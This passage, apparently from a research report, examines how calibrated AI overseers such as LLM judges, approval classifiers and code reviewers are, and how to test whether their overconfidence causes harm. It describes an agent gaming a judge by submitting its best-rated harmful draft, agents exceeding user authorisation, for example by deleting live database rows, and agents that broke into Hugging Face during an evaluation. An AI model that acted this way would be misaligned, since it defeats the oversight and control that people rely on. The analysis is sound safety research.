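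For example, suppose α and δ are both 0.1. At a threshold of 0.95, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 cases, or 6%. The upper limit on the true rate is about 8.8%, so this threshold passes. At 0.90, it disagrees on 21 of 260, or 8.1%. The upper limit is about 10.7%, so the method keeps the threshold at 0.95.

Jung and colleagues tested this on people's choices between chatbot answers, with 500 labelled cases and a target of 85% agreement. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random samples.

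| Method | Cases judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4's verdict if its confidence is at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Lowest threshold with observed agreement above 85%, GPT-4 | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Tested thresholds, three judges in turn | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Choosing the lowest threshold that looked good enough failed almost half the time, because this method tends to pick thresholds that did well by luck. The upper limit leaves a margin for that luck.

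In the last row, Mistral-7B judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, the case goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 is also unsure. Each model has its own tested threshold. In 37% of cases GPT-4 was also unsure and there was no verdict, which in practice means referring the case to a person.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor one makes the overseer refer more cases. Jung and colleagues improved theirs by showing the judge examples of five people's choices, one person at a time, and averaging the judge's probabilities. For GPT-4 on one test, this gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for token probabilities and 0.55 for stated confidence. Most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over different prompts, since examples with random choices gave 0.71.

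The averaging made the system cost 2.8 times as much as having GPT-4 judge everything once. Using a single prompt instead cut the cost to about two-thirds of GPT-4's, and the share of cases judged fell only from 63% to 61%.

Strict error targets require many labeled cases. With δ at 0.1, showing that the error rate is at most 10% takes at least 22 accepted cases, all of them correct. Showing that it is at most 1% takes at least 230, and 0.5% takes 460. A single mistake raises these numbers. High-stakes decisions, where overconfidence does the most harm, call for strict targets and therefore need many labels.

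### Ranges for a judge's ratings

When a judge rates work on a scale, conformal prediction can turn each rating into a range. Developers measure how far the judge's ratings are from people's on n labelled cases, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. They take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and extend the range that far above and below each new rating. With 99 labelled cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, a rating of 4 becomes a range of 3.2 to 4.8.

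The probability that the range contains the rating a person would give is at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In this example, it is between 90% and 91%. This probability is an average over possible samples of labelled cases, so it may be lower for a particular sample. Jung and colleagues' guarantee accounts for this risk with δ.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine more elaborate versions, which use the judge's token scores for every possible rating. When GPT-4o mini rated the factual consistency of summaries, one standard version gave ranges averaging 1.15 points wide that contained the human rating 94% of the time. When it rated reasoning about school mathematics, the ranges averaged 3.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Ranges that wide reflect the judge's uncertainty but give the overseer almost no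 information about the correct rating.

Some versions gave narrower ranges that missed the 90% target. On a reading-comprehension test, one version's ranges contained the human rating only 69% of the time, averaged over 30 random splits. An average this low shouldn't occur if the guarantee's conditions hold. The version may have used the same cases to fit the ranges and to measure their errors, which would matter most on a test with only about 200 cases.

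An overseer could accept work when the whole range is above the pass mark and refer it when the range includes the pass mark. But the guarantee applies to all cases together, not to the accepted ones alone. If an overseer accepts 100 cases out of 1,000 and refers the rest, all 100 accepted ranges could be wrong while 90% of the 1,000 ranges are still right. Jung and colleagues' method avoids this problem by testing the accepted cases directly.

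### What breaks the guarantees

Conformal prediction makes no assumptions about the shape of the data's distribution, but it requires the labelled cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. Jung and colleagues similarly assume that their labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the judge will see. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to several judges, describes the technique as free of assumptions about how the data are distributed, which is true only of the distribution's shape.

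They also tested a mild violation, using labelled answers from one group of chatbots and new answers from another. At every level they tried, more than 90% of runs still met the target. But the questions were of the same kind in both groups, and none of the chatbots was trying to mislead the judge.

An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption that submitted changes resemble the random sample used to set the threshold. If an agent drafts 50 versions of a harmful change and submits the one the judge rates highest, the guarantee no longer applies, even at a lower level, and the judge's confidence doesn't show this. Wang's judges also had thresholds based on measured results, but those thresholds didn't hold once a model had trained against the judges.

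Even without an adversary, the guarantee is an average over accepted cases. A judge that is correct on 94% of 950 routine changes and 30% of 50 security changes still meets a 90% target overall. Developers who care about security changes would have to test the judge separately on a labeled set of them.

### What each method needs

The numbers of labelled cases below are those the researchers used, so they aren't strict minimums.

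| Method | Labelled cases | Access to the judge | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | Its confidence | How often each confidence level is right |
| Probe | 4,000 | Its internal activations | The judge itself and the difficulty of the work |
| Fuser | None to run it, some to choose it | Several judges' verdicts and explanations | How well the fuser weighs the judges' reasons |
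| Tested threshold | About 400 to 500 | Any measure of confidence | The judge and the mix of cases |
| Conformal ranges | About 100 to 800 | Its ratings, and token scores in the versions tested | The judge and the mix of cases |

Developers can check the last column only by labelling new cases. A person would have to check a random sample of the work the overseer accepted as well as the cases it referred, because the referred cases provide no information about the accepted work. If testing had indicated that a threshold would keep errors to at most 10%, but the person found 30 mistakes in 200 accepted cases, the developers would have good reason to replace the threshold.

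## What evidence would show that the risk is serious in practice?

Most of the evidence on overconfidence comes from benchmarks, where a wrong verdict costs nobody anything. For the problem to be serious in ordinary use, five things have to be true of the same system:

1. Current models are overconfident when they oversee real work.
2. Their confidence, stated or implied, decides what happens next.
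3. The flawed work they accept causes losses.
4. Other checks don't catch it first.
5. Cheap recalibration doesn't remove the problem.

Suppose a company's overseer handles 100,000 changes a year, and its confidence decides the outcome of 20% of them. If inflated confidence leads to a wrong acceptance in 1% of those cases, and tests and people catch half of these mistakes, 100 flawed changes a year reach customers. If a simple correction would have stopped 80 of them, 20 remain. Those 20 matter far more if each one exposes customer records than if each one misplaces a button. A small value at any step makes the final number small, so strong evidence that one condition holds can't make up for the absence of another.

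### Error rates from deployed overseers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that takes the user's place in approving or blocking a coding agent's actions, such as running a command. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had dangerously exceeded what the user authorised.

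With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it consists of those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

A 17% miss rate doesn't by itself show overconfidence. Suppose one in 100 of the actions that the classifier checks is dangerous. At Anthropic's two error rates, about 99.8% of approvals would be right, so a classifier that was 99% confident in every approval would be slightly underconfident. If one in five actions were dangerous, about 96% of approvals would be right, and the same classifier would be overconfident by three points. Anthropic publishes neither the classifier's confidence nor the share of dangerous actions.

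Anthropic could probably measure the classifier's confidence, because the first stage answers with a single yes-or-no token whose probability could be recorded. If approvals at 99% confidence were right only 95% of the time in ordinary use, that would be direct evidence for the first condition, while a rate of 99% or higher would count against it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped. In internal use, it approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it, but the paper gives no miss rate for real requests. Those requests came from ones that users had approved, which is weak evidence that they were safe. Anthropic found that its users accept 93% of permission requests, often without paying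 much attention.

Miss rates also depend heavily on which cases the testers choose. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test in which Anthropic's classifier missed 81% of risky actions. The testers deliberately made all 128 scenarios ambiguous, so the 81% figure isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

For code review, the published figures mostly cover the faults that a reviewer reports, not the ones it misses. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's automated reviewer. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Someone would have to look for faults in the other 64% to know whether they deserved a clean review. OpenAI did measure how many faults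 the reviewer catches, but only among faults that people had already found.

Laboratory tests give stronger grounds for concern. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, for example, reviewers were barely better than chance at telling correct code from incorrect code. But those tests don't have the same mix of easy and hard cases that a deployed reviewer sees, and calibration depends on that mix.

### Does confidence decide what happens next?

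Anthropic's and OpenAI's approval systems act on a yes-or-no verdict, and neither company describes using a stated probability. Fixed rules also decide many cases before a model reviews them. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox (a restricted environment). Overconfidence in the reviewer could have affected only the other 720 actions, 713 of which the reviewer approved.

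An approval still implies some confidence that the action is safe, but a missing objection may not. Trębacz and colleagues want their code reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If a fault is real with probability p, reporting it saves S when it is real, checking the comment costs V, and a false alarm costs a further F, then a comment is worthwhile when

p > (V + F)/(S + F)

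Suppose a real fault takes an hour to repair later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The reviewer should then comment only if the fault is at least 21% likely to be real, so it would not comment on a fault it rated 20% likely. If a script merges every change that has no comments, it treats that change as safe despite the reviewer's 20% estimate. The whole system would be overconfident even if the reviewer were perfectly calibrated.

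OpenAI's researchers warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. It is unknown how many teams do this, and the logs needed to find out belong to the companies that use the reviewer.

Confidence can also pass from one model to another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question that several agents handled in sequence. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. This is one case from an experiment, and researchers would need similar records from deployed systems to show that the risk is serious in practice.

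The second condition would hold if logs showed that higher confidence led to less checking of otherwise similar work. It would fail if the same cases went to a person regardless of the model's confidence, for example because a rule sent every database change to an engineer. Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment suggests that some agents do act on their own estimates, but a company can design its approval process so that those estimates have no effect.

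### More exposure, but little evidence of harm

AI-written code is growing much faster than people's capacity to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but had 1.5 times as many reviewers.

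| Share of changes | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

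But the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues also found no clear sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. They point out that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The growth in automated review therefore gives overconfident verdicts more chances to do harm, but it is not evidence that they have done any.

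A company could measure the harm more directly by having a person also review a random 5% of automatically approved changes. If the remaining 95% later caused outages at a higher rate, the company could attribute the difference to the missing human review. Comparing changes that engineers chose to review with those they didn't would be much less informative, because engineers probably pay more attention to risky work.

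For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic used a model to grade the damage in sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used automated approval, compared with 6.3% of those where the user approved each action.

These sessions show that harmful actions get past approval, but the figures don't give the rate across all sessions. Users who choose automated approval may also do different work. Some actions, such as editing files inside the project, skip the classifier, so it can't have been wrong about them. If the comparison is fair, though, automated approval could be overconfident and still cause less harm than the people it replaces. Developers assessing the risk should therefore compare an overseer with the realistic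 alternative as well as with a perfect overseer.

### Would something else catch the mistake?

People, the obvious backup for an automated overseer, also approve things too easily. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same ones.

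| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. So having them check the classifier's approvals would have added almost nothing. They also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and may have had less reason to be careful. An engineer who expects one request a week about a system they maintain would probably do better.

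Developers can also monitor agents after they act. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its agents' coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity. The monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported, and found others. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so there may be cases that both they and the monitor missed. This kind of monitoring can also catch a problem too late to prevent losses.

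In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, an online discussion of this system, a commenter apparently from OpenAI's side says that several monitors, including older models, check each session. This helps to the extent that the monitors make different mistakes. OpenAI could measure this by recording how often the second monitor catches a dangerous action that the first one missed.

Research on teams of agents often finds that checking is weak. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of failures in these teams draws on 1,642 records from seven systems and sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: bad system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate verification of the result. *Maat* (2026) cautions that the percentages for each kind have changed between revisions, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

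*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the taxonomy to compare failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent can approve a wrong final answer only in a run that produced one. The successful runs also show that a bad check doesn't always lead to a bad result. A failed check doesn't necessarily reflect confidence either, since an agent that skips the tests or misreads their output may have no particular view about how likely it is to be right.

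### Replaying old decisions with corrected confidence

A company that logs its overseer's confidence, its decisions and the later outcomes can test directly whether inflated confidence caused losses. It would use part of the log to fit a correction to the confidence scores, then redo the decisions in the remaining cases with corrected scores, keeping each verdict and the threshold for acting on it the same. The difference in losses between the original and redone decisions is the effect of the inflated confidence.

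Suppose an overseer accepted 1,000 changes, of which 900 were good. It was 92% confident in 200 of the 1,000 and 98% confident in the other 800, so it was overconfident by 6.8 percentage points on average. Accepting a good change gains 1 point and accepting a bad one loses 9, so the overseer should accept a change only if it is at least 90% likely to be good. The table shows two ways the 100 bad changes could have been distributed.

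| Good changes among the 200 at 92% | Good changes among the 800 at 98% | Value of the original decisions | Value after the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 97.5% | 0 | 600 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the correction lowers the confidence in 200 changes from 0.92 to 0.6. The overseer then blocks them, which avoids 80 bad changes and gives up 120 good ones. In the second row, the correction sets every confidence to 0.9, which still meets the threshold, so the overseer's decisions stay the same. The measured overconfidence is the same in both rows, but it caused losses only in the first. In the second, the overseer couldn't tell good changes from bad ones.

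The logs can't show whether a blocked change would have worked. The test can mostly avoid this gap, because correcting overconfidence mainly moves changes from accepted to blocked, and the company knows what happened to the changes it accepted. A more serious problem is that the log counts changes with undiscovered faults as successes, so the replay would underestimate the losses.

Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, though they used archived patches instead of deployment logs. They had four models review one patch that passed its tests and one that failed for each of 200 software problems. The prompt set a penalty of 10 for accepting a failing patch and 1 for rejecting a passing one. Under those penalties, a reviewer should reject any patch with more than about a 9% chance of failing.

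They also asked for the same probabilities with a prompt that assigned the same loss to both mistakes. They then used code to apply the 9% rule to both sets of probabilities. The table gives the average loss per pair of patches, which would be 1 if every patch were rejected.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions | Rule applied to probabilities from the high-cost prompt | Rule applied to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
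|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than they would have by rejecting every patch. To lose 3.74 per pair, GPT-5.5 must have accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches. The last two columns use the same patches and the same rule, so the difference between them comes from the probabilities. Three of the four reviewers gave patches a lower average chance of failing when the prompt raised the penalty for accepting a bad one, which is the opposite of caution. Mistral copied the threshold from the prompt as its probability in 37 of 80 cases that the researchers examined.

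Kudum and colleagues then asked for probabilities without mentioning penalties, calibrated them on other problems and applied the 9% rule in code. This reduced every reviewer's loss to 1, because the system accepted no patches. Poorly calibrated probabilities account for 2.53 of GPT-5.5's original loss of 3.74, and decisions that didn't follow the rule account for 0.21. The remaining 1 comes from failing to tell good patches from bad ones, since a perfect reviewer would have lost nothing. Half of the patches were bad by design, and with fewer bad ones the calibrated system would probably accept some.

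The same replay can count for one condition and against another. If correcting the confidence cuts losses sharply, overconfidence was causing harm, but the company has also found an easy remedy. To test the fifth condition, the company needs a second replay that uses only the labels available at the time. Suppose a correction fitted with hindsight recovers 600 points, and one fitted on last quarter's labels recovers 50. The harm is then real, and recalibration does little to fix it. If the second correction recovers 550, the risk is serious only for companies that don't recalibrate.

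In the earlier tests, corrections fitted on one task often worked poorly on another. For code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) describes a single Platt curve as effective for many generation tasks but unreliable or untested for repairing and revising programs. A company could also measure how long a correction stays accurate in a live review queue by repeating the second replay every month.

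### Planting known flaws

Developers can put work with known faults into a review queue and see what the overseer does, much as Anthropic did with its testers, rather than wait for real mistakes. The overseer shouldn't be able to tell that these cases were planted, and a separate system has to stop them from going into use.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) introduced five datasets that suit this kind of test. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth mixes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's note locating or describing the error, so the researchers could check both whether a model rejected a flawed solution and whether it found the right fault.

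Recognizing that a solution is flawed and identifying the error turned out to be different abilities. On expert-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. In one set of programming cases, the arguments reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the problem in only 40% of them, and the human baseline was 26%.

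A planted-flaw test should count a flaw as caught only if the reviewer names it. The test also needs correct changes of the same kind, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every planted flaw.

The main text of *FindTheFlaws* reports no confidence scores, but anyone who reuses the datasets could ask the models for them. Suppose a model reviewer accepts 20 of 200 planted flaws, a miss rate of 10%, give or take about five points. If it was over 95% confident in 18 of those 20, sending the approvals below that level to a person could have caught only two more flaws.

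Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that some of theirs are artificial and may differ from the errors of a model trained in debates or trying to deceive. Using real faults that got past earlier reviews avoids some of this problem. A company could restore these faults in copies of the original changes and send the copies through the review queue again, provided that the reviewing model hasn't seen the later fix.

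Testers also need cases that the developer hasn't used to improve the overseer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier and never saw the rest. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

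### Auditing the most confident acceptances

Tests with planted flaws measure how often an overseer accepts bad work, but not what share of the work it accepts in real use is bad. To estimate that share, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted work, starting with the cases where the overseer was most confident, because those are the least likely to be checked otherwise.

If a share e of these acceptances is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 300, that is 4.9%. So if a random sample of 300 acceptances contains no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, an error-free sample of n puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n, at the same confidence level.

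| Errors found in 300 acceptances | Observed error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1% | about 2.6% |
| 15 | 5% | about 7.6% |

If the overseer was 99% confident in all of these cases, we would expect about three errors. Fifteen would be strong evidence that it was overconfident, and none would be good evidence that its confidence was roughly right.

Collecting 300 approvals takes fairly little work, since about 4,200 agent actions would produce that many at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot. But an error rate limit of 1% isn't low enough for every purpose. If one bad approval does as much harm as 1,000 good ones do good, the error rate has to be below about 0.1%, and showing that takes about 3,000 approvals without an error.

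The calculation assumes that the auditors find every error. If they find only half, the limit from a clean sample of 300 is 2% instead of 1%. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a speaker says even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge review comments on code they didn't maintain. Auditors would therefore need more time than an ordinary reviewer, access to the people who maintain the code, and permission to run it. Planting a few flaws in the sample would show how many errors they miss.

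### Ruling out other explanations

An overseer can accept something harmful for reasons other than overconfidence, and the remedies differ.

| Possible cause | What to try on the same cases | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Correct the confidence and keep the threshold | Losses fall, and the overseer still accepts a useful amount of work |
| Poor discrimination | Correct the confidence and keep the threshold | The overseer has to block or refer nearly everything, or losses don't fall |
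| Missing information | Give the overseer the missing file or test result | Its wrong verdicts change |
| Badly chosen threshold | Work out the threshold from the actual costs | The threshold would be wrong even if the confidence were accurate |
| Ignored warning | Look up the verdict from before the loss | The overseer had objected |

The fourth row needs careful interpretation, because raising a threshold can have the same effect as lowering inflated confidence. In the replay example, a threshold of 0.95 would also have recovered the 600 points. But 0.9 was the right threshold given the consequences involved, so the problem was the inflated confidence.

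Anthropic's figures show how much a developer's choices can affect a classifier's errors. The first stage of its classifier is a quick filter, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. With both stages, the classifier missed 17% and blocked 0.4%, so more than half of the dangerous actions it missed were ones that the first stage had flagged and the second stage cleared.

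Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm each kind of error does. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using the first stage alone would be better only if missing a dangerous action did at least 780 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. According to Anthropic, the agent typically needs one retry after a wrong block. Deleting a live database could easily do more harm than 780 retries, but most dangerous actions may do less.

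In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a user's request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Such a miss could be overconfidence about what the user wants, or a close call that the classifier got wrong at, say, 55% confidence. Nobody can tell which without the confidence figures.

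More information might not have helped. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. When Anthropic added these, the classifier performed worse on the dangerous actions.

Incident reports are often evidence of a cause other than overconfidence in the overseeing model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, during a security evaluation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*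 (2026) states that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

These accounts describe ignored warnings and missing oversight, not an automated reviewer that approved the agents' actions with high confidence, so the incident isn't evidence that overconfident reviewers cause harm. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) distinguishes failures in agent teams where no agent rechecked the work from those where an agent detected the problem but it went uncorrected. Better calibration would do little to prevent either kind of failure.

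To tell these causes apart after a loss, a company needs a record of the overseer's verdict and confidence, the threshold in force, the material the overseer saw, and whether anyone overruled the verdict. If the log records only that the overseer approved the action, every explanation except an ignored warning remains possible.
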